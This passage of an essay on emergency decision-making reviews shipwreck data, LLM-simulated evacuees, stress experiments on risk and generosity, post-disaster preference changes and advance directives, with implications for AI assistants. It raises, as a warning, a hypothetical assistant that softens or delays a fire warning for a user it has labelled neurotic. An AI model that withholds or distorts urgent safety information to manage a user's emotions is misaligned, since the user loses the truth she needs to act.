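The crew's higher survival rate is also hard to interpret. It may reflect selfishness, but crew members knew the ship, often had emergency training, and probably heard early how serious the situation was. Some of them also had to be in the lifeboats to handle them, so even a crew that did its duty could have had some advantage. First-class passengers on the *Titanic* may have bargained their way into lifeboats, as Torgler suggests, or may just have had cabins closer to the boats.

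Two of Elinder and Erixson's other findings also suggest that survival is a poor measure of concern for others. The survival gap between men and women narrowed after the First World War, and one explanation they offer is that more women could swim and their clothes were less restrictive, neither of which depends on how much men cared. Passengers travelling in a group were also less likely to survive than those travelling alone. We would expect this if people waited for their companions or went back to look for them instead of acting purely for themselves, although groups may also move more slowly for other reasons.

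Survival patterns are also a poor test for panic. Savage (2016), in *Surviving the Storm*, argues that if survival depends systematically on people's characteristics, they must have behaved predictably and so cannot have panicked. But survival would also depend systematically on strength if the strongest people in a panicked crowd trampled everyone else.

The shipwreck data therefore refute the claim that chivalry is normal at sea much better than they show how much people care about each other. They give little reason to reject the sociologists' view that most people continue to help those around them, especially since the sociologists mainly studied what people did, while the economists studied who survived. The most useful everyday information for predicting behaviour is probably who is attached to whom, who is responsible for whom and who gives the orders.

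### Simulated people who panic

Some developers now use language models to simulate people in evacuations. In *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations*, Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to make decisions for 600 simulated office workers in a burning building. Each worker received up to five increasingly serious warnings, 30 seconds apart. After each warning, the model chose whether the worker would evacuate, keep working or panic. Workers who panicked stayed where they were until someone helped them.

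The researchers gave the workers personalities by listing adjectives in the model's instructions. They used 100 workers of each of six types. Five types scored high on one of the five standard personality traits and low on the other four, and the sixth was neutral. The "neurotic" workers, whom the instructions described as anxious, impulsive and emotionally unstable, consistently chose to panic. All of the neutral and conscientious workers evacuated, but only 20% of the extraverted workers did. One of the other extraverted workers explained that it could see thick smoke and flames but didn't want to lose its progress on some code.

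In a smaller test, agreeable and neutral workers always stopped to help a panicking colleague, while conscientious and open ones always refused. The refusals may not be due to conscientiousness or openness, because each type scored low on every trait except its own. The conscientious and open workers' instructions therefore also described them as selfish, unkind and uncooperative, and the neurotic workers' instructions described them as careless, distrustful and unintelligent. The researchers also set the model to be as predictable as possible, so the responses of 100 workers with the same description are closer to one answer repeated than to the answers of 100 separate people.

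The experiment shows that changing the description of a simulated person changes what the language model has that person do. It provides no evidence that anxious people panic in fires. Calzolari and colleagues have not yet compared their simulation with real evacuations, though they plan to. They define panic as standing still and waiting for help, which is nearly the reverse of the flight that sociologists looked for and seldom found. In their first decision, the simulated people also had no option to look for a friend, ask a colleague what was going on or warn the next room, which are the kinds of things people at the supper club did.

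To justify a rule that neurotic people panic, researchers would need to measure people's personalities before an emergency and then record how they behaved during it. Filming unannounced drills could be a start. The rule would also have to predict behaviour better than simpler facts, such as whether the person was alone, could see an exit or had someone to look after.

Until then, building it into a system that acts for people could do harm. An assistant that had labelled its user neurotic based on years of worried messages might soften or delay a fire warning to keep her calm. People have made this mistake too. During the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Clarke writes, the utility's representatives hid how serious the accident was because they wanted to limit panic.

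## Risk and social choices under acute stress

An alarm might also change what someone values by changing her physical state. Under acute stress, the sympathetic nervous system releases adrenaline and noradrenaline almost at once. A slower chain of hormones makes the adrenal glands release cortisol, which peaks roughly 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins. The *Lusitania* sank in about 18 minutes, so its passengers probably made most of their choices before that peak. Yet Mulay, Doehring and colleagues (2025) point out in *Making decisions immediately post-stress* that earlier research on risk has mostly tested people at the cortisol peak.

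Researchers mostly cause stress in the laboratory in one of two ways. In the cold pressor test, people hold a hand or arm in near-freezing water for up to three minutes. In the Trier Social Stress Test, they give a speech, often as a mock job interview, and then do mental arithmetic in front of judges who offer no encouragement. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues, 2022) combined the two. Participants spoke for five minutes about the circumstances of their own death, counted down from 2,043 in steps of 17, and then put an arm in icy water.

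### Three reasons to turn down a gamble

Suppose the commuter turns down a coin flip that would win her $12 or lose her $5. She may dislike risk, she may weigh losses more heavily than gains, or she may have chosen carelessly. *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016) uses a model with a separate parameter for each explanation, with ρ for her attitude to risk, λ for the weight she gives losses and μ for how consistently she chooses. A gain of x dollars is worth x^ρ to her, and a loss of x dollars is worth −λx^ρ. The utility of a coin flip is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes. The choice formula from the opening section, with μ in place of m, converts the difference between that utility and the utility of the sure amount into a probability of gambling.

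The first number, ρ, is her risk attitude, and a value below 1 means she is cautious when choosing between possible gains. The second, λ, is her loss aversion, and a value of 2 means losses count twice as much as equal gains. The third, μ, is her consistency. As with m, a low value could mean either that her choices are noisier or that she cares less about money in general.

Most studies of stress and risk have instead counted how often people gamble. The table shows why that isn't enough. It gives the chance that a hypothetical woman with ρ = 1, λ = 2 and μ = 1 accepts each of three coin flips, and how that chance changes if one of these values is different.

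| | $12 or −$5, against nothing | $12 or nothing, against a sure $5 | $8 or nothing, against a sure $5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 73% | 73% | 27% | 58% |
| Less consistent (μ = 0.5) | 62% | 62% | 38% | 54% |
| More loss-averse (λ = 2.2) | 62% | 73% | 27% | 54% |
| More risk-averse (ρ = 0.96) | 68% | 68% | 27% | 54% |

The count falls from 58% to 54% in every case, and only the pattern across the gambles distinguishes them. The count could also stay steady despite changes, if they went in opposite directions and cancelled out.

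The effect of noise on the count depends on the gambles, because noise pulls the probability of taking each one towards 50%. It therefore looks like caution if most of the gambles are attractive and like daring if most are bad. Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, compared 16 closely related experiments and found the problem acknowledged in only two.

### The cold-water experiment

Sokol-Hessner and colleagues tested 120 people on two days, about five days apart. Each day, participants had an equal chance of putting an arm in ice water or lukewarm water for three minutes. About ten minutes later, they each made 150 choices between a coin flip and a sure amount of money. In 120 of the choices, the coin flip could win or lose money and the sure amount was $0. The other 30 involved only gains. Participants started each day with $30, and the experimenters added or subtracted the results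 of 15 randomly picked choices.

Cortisol rose after the ice water, but the three numbers hardly changed. The last column gives the 95% interval for the average change, converted into percentages.

| | Control | Stress | Plausible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk attitude (ρ) | 0.92 | 0.92 | −5% to +6% |
| Loss aversion (λ) | 2.22 | 2.19 | −12% to +13% |
| Consistency (μ) | 25.9 | 25.8 | −15% to +17% |

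μ depends on the units of money, so it can't be compared with the value of 1 in the invented example. People whose cortisol rose more didn't choose differently either. Returning for a second day had a larger effect than the ice water, with loss aversion rising to 2.57 and consistency to 34.3, so preferences estimated from routine behaviour can change without an emergency.

These intervals rule out large average changes but not small ones. In the invented example, the halving of the woman's consistency would fall far outside them, while her changes in loss aversion and risk attitude would fall inside. The average change could also be zero even if some people become bolder under stress and others more cautious, and that difference would matter to an agent acting for one of them.

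Parslow and Rose got a similar result with 194 people and the public-speaking test. Participants worked down lists of choices between two coin flips, one of which got steadily better. Switching to the improving option and then back again was a mistake, regardless of a person's taste for risk. After allowing for such mistakes, Parslow and Rose found no overall change in risk attitudes. Women seemed slightly more cautious under stress, but the evidence for a difference between the sexes was inconclusive. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably but could easily have missed a small one.

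### Why other studies find more risk-taking

Starcke and Brand's meta-analysis of 32 studies, with 1,829 participants, found that stressed people make riskier decisions, but this conflicts with the two experiments less than it seems to. According to Dreyer and colleagues' summary, the effect was 0.26 standard deviations in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy, and 0.01 in other tasks. An effect of 0.26 means that a random stressed person takes more risks than a random unstressed one about 57% of the time. Social stressors such as the speech test had an effect of 0.19, while physical ones such as cold water had one of 0.09, which could be chance. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues used cold water and a task in which gambling was not generally a mistake, so the meta-analysis gives little reason to expect that they would have found an effect of stress.

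Extra noise in people's choices could produce much of this pattern, because people who usually avoid bad gambles will take more of them if they make more mistakes. Several of the popular tasks are also hard. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks and have to learn that the two with the biggest wins lose money in the long run. A stressed player who keeps drawing from those decks may just be slow to learn. Another meta-analysis, *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), found that stress impairs working memory and the ability to switch between ideas.

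This explanation is plausible but unproven, because most of the studies didn't measure noise separately. If it is right, the commuter might walk into a smoky corridor because she has forgotten the other exit, not because she cares less about smoke.

Mulay and colleagues found the opposite effect. They gave 40 people in a brain scanner arithmetic problems with less time than they usually needed. Immediately afterwards, participants chose between a sure payment and a gamble with the same average payoff. They gambled 37.1% of the time after this test and 40.9% after an easier version. None of the choices involved a loss, so loss aversion can't explain the difference. More random choices probably can't explain it either, since they would have moved the figure towards 50%.

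People may have become more cautious, or they may have treated the odds differently, since the chance of winning varied from 10% to 50%. Mulay and colleagues suggest that the sure payment took less mental effort to evaluate. Consistent with this, a brain region involved in cognitive control was less active during decisions after stress. But the difference is under four percentage points, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues' results don't rule out an effect this small.

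### Timing and cortisol

The studies may disagree because they tested people at different times after stress began. Pabst and colleagues found that people took fewer risks 5 and 18 minutes after stress began and more at 28 minutes, when cortisol was at its peak. Mulay and colleagues' result fits that account. But Bendahan and colleagues, in *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, found nearly the reverse, with participants less cautious shortly after stress and more cautious at 45 minutes. Pabst and colleagues used a dice game with possible losses, while Bendahan and colleagues used lotteries with only gains, so the effect of timing may depend on the task. Knowing how long ago the stress began is therefore not yet enough to predict whether people will be more or less cautious.

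Studies also disagree about how cortisol responses relate to risk-taking under stress. Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014), in *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, found more risk-seeking for gains, but only among the 26 of 55 stressed participants whose cortisol clearly rose. In Dreyer and colleagues' study of 80 students, the stressed participants with small cortisol rises made riskier choices. Both comparisons are weak because neither study randomly assigned the size of the cortisol response, so people who respond strongly may differ in other ways that affect how they gamble.

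*Unpacking the Link Between Hormonal Fluctuations and Risk-Taking* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) pooled 66 results on cortisol from 3,933 people and found an average effect of −0.04 (interval −0.17 to 0.09). An average near zero is about what we would expect if the differences between findings were mostly due to chance, but it would also fit real effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

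Their analysis did link testosterone to slightly more risk-taking, with an effect size of 0.22. Sánchez Rodríguez, Bailo and colleagues (2026), in *No relationship between testosterone and risk aversion*, instead found a correlation of almost exactly zero across 52 studies and 17,340 people. However, 51 of their 94 results relied on relative finger length, a doubtful stand-in for the hormone. Neither finding gives a forecaster much reason to include hormone levels in a model of how someone will behave in a fire.

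### Smaller rewards sooner

People under stress might also care less about the future. Psychologists measure this by offering, for example, €20 now or €40 in a month. They often assume that a reward A after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD) today, where a higher k means more impatience. Someone who values those two offers equally has a k of 1 per month.

Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled 11 experiments with 1,097 people. The average effect was −0.18 standard deviations, where a negative number means more impatience under stress. The interval, −0.57 to 0.20, was wide enough to include a moderate increase in impatience. Without one small cold-water study, whose result was far from the others, the effect was −0.03, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.11. This is fairly good evidence that stress has little average effect on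 people's willingness to wait for money.

Most of the delays in these experiments lasted between a week and a year, whereas someone in a fire may have to decide whether to wait two minutes for a stairwell to clear. Forbes and colleagues also point out that no study had made the reward relevant to the source of the stress. People might be quite impatient for a relevant reward, such as a towel when their arm is in ice water.

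### Generosity, trust and punishment

Studies of generosity under stress have contradicted each other for years. *The Social Dimension of Stress Reactivity* (von Dawans and colleagues, 2012) found that stressed men were more trusting, more trustworthy and readier to share. In a later study, *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress*, stressed participants gave away 37 tokens on average, compared with 29 for the others. But *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* (Forbes, Aydogan and colleagues, 2024) found that stressed people were less willing to work for someone else's benefit, especially if they were more selfish to begin with. Bendahan and colleagues also found that stressed people showed less regard for a third party whom their gamble might harm.

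Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm (2022), in *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?*, combined 23 studies of economic games, with 2,197 participants. On average, generosity and cooperation were 0.06 standard deviations lower under stress, and willingness to pay to punish others was 0.11 lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The type of stressor, the participants' sex and the delay before the task made no clear difference, but results varied with whether the money went to a person or a charity. Without other information, an analyst should probably assume that a person's concern for others stays about the same under acute stress.

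*No effect of glucocorticoid and noradrenergic activity on consistency in prosocial choice* (Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher, 2025) tested more directly whether preferences learned in one bodily state hold in another. The researchers gave 129 people a drug form of cortisol, a drug that increases noradrenaline, both drugs or a placebo. Participants divided money with their best friend or a stranger 160 times, from 20 minutes before taking the pills until more than three hours after. The researchers varied the cost of giving by deducting part of the money going to either the participant or the recipient.

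Varying the cost of giving can reveal a change in values, because the choices then contradict each other. Suppose that before the pills, a woman has €12 to divide and loses half of whatever she keeps. She ends up with €5 and her friend gets €2. An hour later, her friend loses half of whatever she gives, and she chooses €2 for herself and €5 for her friend. Both times, she could have chosen the other split and had €3 left over. If she always prefers having more money to share between them, no single ranking of the splits can explain both choices. Her choices could be consistent within each session, and the contradiction would appear only when the analyst compared the two sets.

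Lüpken and colleagues pooled all the choices and found moderate evidence that the drugs didn't affect consistency, and evidence that they didn't affect how much people shared. Participants shared somewhat less by the end of the session, whichever pills they had taken. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of consistency has weaknesses, and small changes in generosity may not produce contradictory choices. They also couldn't confirm from saliva that the noradrenaline drug had worked as intended. The cortisol drug clearly had, at a dose that produces cortisol levels like those after intense stress, but participants took it without facing any threat.

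### Allies and sources of stress

The average effect on generosity may be close to zero because stress makes people kinder to some and harsher to others. Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues (*Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors*, 2026) put 121 people through the public-speaking test. They then had them play four rounds of several money games, first with other young people and then with the judges. The table gives the average number of rounds out of four in which they made each choice.

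| | With peers | With judges |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other player | 2.52 | 2.02 |
| Repaid trust | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| Shared | 2.83 | 2.27 |
| Punished an unfair offer | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The experiment can't show that stress made participants treat their peers and the judges differently, as Setionago (2026) explains in a news report, despite its headline, *A new study explains why stress makes us both cooperative and defensive*. Everyone went through the stress test, so we don't know how calm people would have treated the same judges. Participants might be less generous to staff in white coats even when calm. They also always played with their peers first, so the order might explain some of the difference. If stress were the cause, we might also expect participants with a stronger stress response to treat the two groups more differently, but they didn't.

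*The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision Making* describes an experiment that included both stressed and unstressed people. Unstressed people gambled about as much money as they entrusted to a partner in a matching game. Stressed people gambled more but entrusted less. Someone's record of financial risk-taking might therefore be a reasonable guide to how far they trust strangers when calm, but a poor one in an emergency.

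None of this directly tests Drury's idea that shared danger turns strangers into a group. Oswald and colleagues deliberately chose peers who had not been through the stress test. A better test would compare how people treat a stranger who gave a speech alongside them with how they treat a stranger who read a magazine instead.

### Deciding against the clock

Emergencies also leave little time to think. Frey and his colleagues argued that people on a fast-sinking ship act on selfish instincts. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published evidence for almost the opposite view, that people's first impulse is to cooperate. In one experiment, each person in a group of four strangers could put money into a common pot, which the experimenters enlarged and split equally. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds.

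In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and Peter Verkoeijen led a replication of the experiment in 21 laboratories. People under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is effectively no difference. When the researchers dropped everyone who had broken the time rule, as the original analysis had done, people under time pressure seemed to contribute about 10 percentage points more.

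The second figure is probably a selection effect, because about 66% of the people under time pressure missed the deadline and were dropped from the analysis. Suppose that a third of people are quick and contribute 60% of their money, the rest are slow and contribute 50%, and time pressure doesn't change what anyone gives. Dropping everyone who missed the deadline leaves only the quick people in the time-pressure group, so that group averages 60%. Nearly everyone told to wait manages to do so, so the other group keeps its slow people and averages about 53%. Time pressure then seems to raise contributions by about seven points, but the whole difference comes from the exclusions.

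The replication therefore does not support the view that haste makes people either generous or selfish. This is consistent with Elinder and Erixson, who did not find that women did worse on ships that sank quickly. But most people missed the ten-second deadline, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how people choose when they have only ten seconds.

### From cold water to a fire

These experiments differ from a fire in ways that could matter a great deal. In most of them, the stress was over before the choices began. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues' participants had dried their arms after the ice water and sat quietly for eight minutes. They knew the odds, had practised the task and could lose only modest amounts of money. Most importantly, the gambles were unrelated to the ice water. A person in a burning building is choosing how to escape the thing that frightens her, and fear may affect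 that choice without affecting how she feels about a $5 loss.

Another objection is that the stress was mild. *Heightened SAM- and HPA-axis activity during acute stress impairs decision-making* (van Herk, Schilder and colleagues, 2024) reviews research relevant to people who make far-reaching decisions under intense stress, and concludes that acute stress impairs the mental processes those decisions require. Lüpken and colleagues' results with a high dose of cortisol suggest that the hormone alone doesn't change people's values, but terror still might. Long emergencies, such as a week-long flood, may also affect people differently from short ones, such as a fire. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became more averse to risk after taking cortisol for eight days.

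Laboratory studies might also understate how much people help. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* argues that stress can prompt people to help when someone's need is urgent and obvious. Hardly any economic games include such a need, so how someone divides €12 with a comfortable stranger is poor evidence of what they would do if they saw him fall on the stairs.

Even so, the experiments are evidence against the common assumption that a racing heart or a surge of cortisol is enough to change someone's values. They can't show that the commuter's values would stay the same in a fire, and studies that measure both stress and repeated choices in people in real danger seem to be very rare. Researchers could start with firefighters, offering them the same gambles on a quiet shift and just after they leave a burning building, and then asking them to choose routes through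 a training building filled with real smoke.

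## Preferences before and after a disaster

The body's stress response fades within hours, but living through a disaster could change someone for much longer. After escaping a fire, the commuter might take fewer risks for years, or she might decide that life is too short to be careful. Months or years after a disaster, economists offer survivors gambles or ask about their attitudes. The answers help to show whether routine data from before the disaster still describes them, though not what they wanted during it.

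The best design is to survey the same people before and after a disaster, then compare how preferences changed in hard-hit areas and in areas it spared. Such studies are uncommon because researchers don't know in advance where a disaster will strike. They also lose participants who die or move away, and researchers can mistake the effects of another local event for those of the disaster.

More often, researchers measure preferences only once, after the disaster, and compare people in affected and unaffected places. This assumes that both groups would have answered alike without the disaster, which may be false if cautious people avoid living on floodplains.

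### Japan's 2011 earthquake

In *Do Risk Preferences Change?*, Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe (2015) used the better design. In a national survey, 3,221 people answered questions a month or two before the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011 and again 10 or 11 months after it. Both times, they said which of eight prices they would pay for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning ¥100,000 (about $1,000). The survey stated the odds and the prize, so a change in people's beliefs about either is unlikely to explain a change in their answers.

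The researchers measured risk aversion as 1 − λ/50,000, where λ is the most, in yen, that someone would pay for the ticket and 50,000 yen is the ticket's average value. Someone who would pay the full average value scores 0, and someone who would pay almost nothing scores nearly 1. Before the earthquake, men averaged 0.74 and women 0.87.

Women's answers showed no reliable change. For men, the change depended on X, the local strength of the shaking on Japan's seismic scale, where most people are startled at 4 and struggle to stay standing at about 6:

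Change = 0.004 + 0.009X − 0.039 × (X − 4, if X is above 4)

| Shaking | Change in men's risk aversion | Change in price they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.004 | −¥200 |
| 4 | +0.040 | −¥2,000 |
| 6 | −0.020 | +¥1,000 |

Hanaoka and colleagues emphasise the difference between men at intensity 4 and men at intensity 6, which is about half the original gap between men and women. But two-thirds of that difference comes from men at intensity 4 becoming more cautious, and that change is uncertain. Men at intensity 6 would pay only about ¥1,200 more than men who felt no shaking. The abstract of a 2017 revision reports that the effects on men were almost as large five years after the earthquake.

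The effect disappeared in an analysis of only the answers given after the earthquake. Before the earthquake, risk-averse people had tended to live where the government predicted a lower chance of a major earthquake, so residents' risk aversion already differed between places. The survey also covered very few of the coastal towns that the tsunami struck, and none of the municipalities that the nuclear accident directly affected. Its results are therefore better evidence about the effects of experiencing strong shaking than about the effects of losing a home.

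### More caution in Indonesia and Vietnam

Cameron and Shah (2013), in *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, found the opposite in rural East Java. They offered about 1,550 people in 120 villages a choice of six gambles for real money, with prizes of up to four days' wages. Overall, 17% chose one of the two riskiest. People whose village had suffered a flood or earthquake in the previous three years were 7 percentage points less likely to do so.

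That is a large effect, but only about 10% of the villages had suffered a disaster. This implies roughly 155 people in a dozen villages, so the gap amounts to about 11 people's choices. Cameron and Shah surveyed everyone after the disasters. Hit and spared villages looked similar in most respects, but the Japanese results show that unmeasured differences can matter.

In Vietnam, Reynaud and Aubert (2019), in *Does flood experience modify risk preferences?*, also used lotteries with real money, but some of theirs involved losses. People in recently flooded villages were more cautious than others when choosing between losses, but no different when choosing between gains. They were readier to accept a certain loss to avoid risking a bigger one, roughly as people do when they buy insurance.

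Kiely and Sugastti (2026), in *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences*, followed 572 heads of household in rural Vietnam from 2008, the year before Typhoon Ketsana. Respondents rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. For each standard deviation of extra rain during the storm, willingness fell by 0.11 standard deviations after one year and by 0.14, or about 0.4 points on the scale, after four. After a drop of that size, a randomly chosen person from a village with one standard deviation more rain would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person from a less rainy village about 54% of the time.

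This study has measurements from before the storm, but its sample came from only three provinces, and one of them received most of the extra rain. Anything else that affected that province differently, such as a fall in local crop prices, could look like an effect of the typhoon. Kiely and Sugastti found no sign that insurance spending was changing differently in the wetter villages before the storm. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check covers only one earlier year and uses a different measure.

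### Changes that fade or reverse

Some effects of disasters on preferences don't last. In *Evolution of Risk Aversion over Five Years after a Major Natural Disaster*, Ingwersen, Frankenberg and Thomas (2023) asked people after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami to choose between hypothetical incomes. Those directly exposed to the tsunami were at first more willing to take risks than those who were not, but the difference disappeared within about a year. In *The Stability and Evolution of Risk Attitudes and Time Preferences*, Rockmore (2021) found strong effects a year after the 2006 Yogyakarta earthquake, which differed between men and women. These effects had completely disappeared within eight years, and Rockmore thinks recovery efforts helped to shorten them.

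The direction of a disaster's effect on risk preferences can also change over time. According to *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?*, Eckel and colleagues found that people who had fled Hurricane Katrina were more tolerant of risk soon afterwards but moderately more averse to it a year later. A single survey could have found either result, depending on when it was done.

There is less evidence about patience and generosity, and it is no more consistent. *More than just a bad day?* reports that Cassar and colleagues found the 2004 tsunami made people in Thailand more impatient, more helpful to others and more averse to risk. Callen studied workers in Sri Lanka after the same tsunami and found no change in their attitudes to risk. *“Save for a rainy day” or “live in the moment”?* reports that he also found exposed workers were more patient.

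### Why the results conflict

The studies may disagree partly because they asked different questions. A price for a lottery ticket, a gamble for several days' wages and a rating of one's own boldness may not measure the same thing. Reynaud and Aubert describe a Chinese study by Li and colleagues in which people after a disaster preferred a sure loss to a risky one but a risky gain to a sure one, so they became more cautious about losses and less cautious about gains. A researcher who asked about only gains or only losses would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Different questions can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Cameron and Shah used gambles that involved only gains and still found more caution.

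Reviewers disagree even about what earlier studies found. Reynaud and Aubert cite Said and colleagues' study of floods in Pakistan as finding more risk-taking, while Kiely and Sugastti cite it as finding less. Kiely and Sugastti also classify Reynaud and Aubert's own study as finding the opposite of its stated conclusion.

Alternatively, survivors' beliefs may have changed while their preferences stayed the same. Suppose the commuter has $10,000 in savings, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. Someone offers her a coin flip that would win her $3,000 or lose her $2,000. If she thinks there is a 12% chance that a flood will cost her $6,000 this year, she should accept. If she thinks the chance is 43%, she should refuse, even with the same preferences, because losing both the bet and the $6,000 would leave her with only $2,000.

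Those percentages are close to what Cameron and Shah's respondents believed. People who had experienced a flood put the chance of another in the next year at 43% on average, compared with 12% among people who had not. The historical rate was about 3%. But people who had experienced an earthquake were hardly more likely than others to expect another (18% versus 17%), so beliefs explain the caution better after floods than after earthquakes.

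Changed beliefs explain the typhoon results less well. People in wetter villages expected more storms a year later. After four years they no longer did, but they were still more cautious. Accounting for their expectations barely changed the one-year effect, from 0.112 to 0.115 standard deviations.

Kiely and Sugastti favour a psychological explanation, because people in wetter villages had also become more pessimistic about their own future. Controlling for pessimism reduced the effect from 0.112 to 0.090, so about 80% of it remained. Gloomy people might also rate both their prospects and their boldness low, without one causing the other.

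Financial losses seem to explain little of the effect of disasters on preferences. Adjusting for lost assets, lost income or extra spending changed the typhoon effect only slightly, to between 0.104 and 0.118. Cameron and Shah used a separate Indonesian survey to check for the effects of financial losses and aid. People who received more aid took more risks in one of two hypothetical games, but adjusting for aid and losses didn't remove the link between disasters and caution. These checks may miss some of the influence of losses, because people may report their losses inaccurately, and adjusting for a poor measure of losses removes only part of their influence.

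In the Japanese study, the effect came mainly from the 810 men whose reported income stayed in the same bracket, with no clear effect among the 344 whose income rose or the 360 whose income fell. This counts against the idea that compensation payments made men bolder. But if the shaking itself had changed them, we would expect some effect in all three groups. The two smaller groups may have been too small to show one.

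Migration could also bias the results if cautious people leave after a disaster and bolder ones stay. Hanaoka and colleagues found that the 60 men who moved had similar attitudes to risk beforehand to those who stayed, and that men in harder-hit places were no more likely to move. Cameron and Shah found no link between disasters and leaving the village. Neither result is strong evidence about disasters that force whole towns to evacuate.

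Kiely and Sugastti note a pattern, first documented by Liebenehm and colleagues, in which survivors become more tolerant of risk in rich countries and less tolerant in poor ones. The tsunami study is an exception. The pattern might reflect better insurance and public aid in rich countries, but the studies also differ in their questions, timing and the severity of the disaster.

Selective publication could produce conflicting results even if disasters had no effect. If researchers ran 200 studies, about five would find significantly more caution by chance and another five significantly more daring. Journals that preferred striking results would publish both sets. But journals do publish some null results, including Callen's on risk and Voors and colleagues' finding that drought and heavy rain had no significant effect on attitudes to risk in Burundi, so any such selection is only partial.

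### How much people change anyway

Reynaud and Aubert cite a review by Chuang and Schechter, who suggest that the findings may conflict because choices in experiments are too noisy. The Japanese survey provides a way to check how noisy they are. Hanaoka and colleagues sorted men's answers into nine categories of risk aversion and published how many men moved from each category to every other, which the table summarises.

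| | Shaking of 4 or more (534 men) | Weaker or no shaking (980 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Same category both times | 29% | 32% |
| Became more tolerant of risk | 34% | 31% |
| Became more averse to risk | 37% | 37% |
| Moved two or more categories | 29% | 29% |
| Correlation between the two answers | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Even without strong shaking, about two-thirds of men changed category in a year, and nearly three in ten moved at least two categories. Answers were no less stable among men who experienced stronger shaking. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of shaking, because men became more willing to take risks only where its intensity exceeded about 5.3. But even in the researchers' model, which uses the exact intensity, shaking explains only about 0.4% of the variation in how much men's answers changed.

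The ordinary movement in measured preferences could be noise in people's choices, or real change caused by a new job or baby. Asking the same question again after a week would help to separate the two, since few people's lives change much in that time. If most of the movement is noise, averaging many choices could give a system a steadier estimate. If most of it is real, preferences learned a year ago may be out of date even without a disaster.

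### Serving the same person afterwards

Suppose an assistant has managed the commuter's money and travel for five years when a flood ruins her flat. Based on the evidence, the assistant has little reason to discard what it has learned about her attitude to risk. It also shouldn't assume that flood survivors are cautious, because the average effects are small and nobody can yet predict their direction reliably. If her next few choices look unusually timid, that could easily be ordinary variation.

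An assistant needs to update its estimates of her circumstances and beliefs much sooner. She has lost savings, so a safer investment may now suit her even if her preferences haven't changed. She may also expect another flood. If she overestimates the chance, the assistant might help her more by giving her better information than by silently treating her fear as a new preference.

After a disaster, some of the commuter's preferences may change only for the hazard she experienced. *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase* compares people from Hubei, the province where the pandemic began, with people from the rest of China. The two groups differed in social distancing but not in general attitudes to risk, whether measured by a game with real earnings or by how they described themselves. Similarly, the commuter might refuse ground-floor hotel rooms for years and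 still want the same pension fund. An assistant would be making a mistake if it moved her savings into cash because she avoids those rooms.

It should also keep her choices from the first months separate from the older record, since some effects fade within a year and others may reverse. For a decision that is hard to undo, such as selling the flat, it could ask her now and, if the sale can wait, ask again several months later. If she gives the same new answer both times, that should count for more than the studies of other survivors, because a small average effect doesn't rule out a large change in one person.

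## Medical choices made before the crisis

After a flood, an assistant can ask the commuter whether she still wants to sell her flat, unless the flood has left her unconscious in hospital. Someone else may then have to decide whether doctors should try to restart her heart if it stops. Doctors have faced this problem for decades, so medicine has unusually direct evidence on how well people's earlier wishes serve them in a crisis.

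A patient who can no longer make decisions may have written an advance directive, a document that records which treatments she would want. Many people never write one, and no directive covers every situation. When no directive applies, most US states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who must make the choice the patient would have made, a standard ethicists call substituted judgment (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, 2007). Researchers have begun to build preference predictors, algorithms that estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose.

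An advance directive should be much better evidence of what a person wants in an emergency than years of commuting behaviour, because it addresses the emergency directly. But it is still a stated preference, and the person may have been healthy and calm when she wrote it.

### How long a treatment wish lasts

Two reviews seem to disagree about whether people's preferences about end-of-life care last. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with enough data to measure this. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients. In 10 of these, at least half of the patients changed their minds.

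Much of the conflict may come from how the researchers counted. Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable if she changed her answer at least once, so studies that ask more often will find more unstable patients. Suppose each patient has a 10% chance of changing her answer between one assessment and the next. After two assessments, 10% have changed at least once. After seven, the most in any of the studies, 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% have, even though the chance of changing between assessments is still 10%. In the 15 better studies, each extra assessment was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing, much as in this example. Murali and colleagues point out that earlier reviews drew on studies with only two assessments a short time apart.

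A doctor with a patient's directive needs to know how likely it is that the recorded wish matches what the patient would want now, not whether the patient ever wavered. A patient who refused resuscitation, later accepted it, and then refused it again counts as unstable, even though her original directive still matches what she wants.

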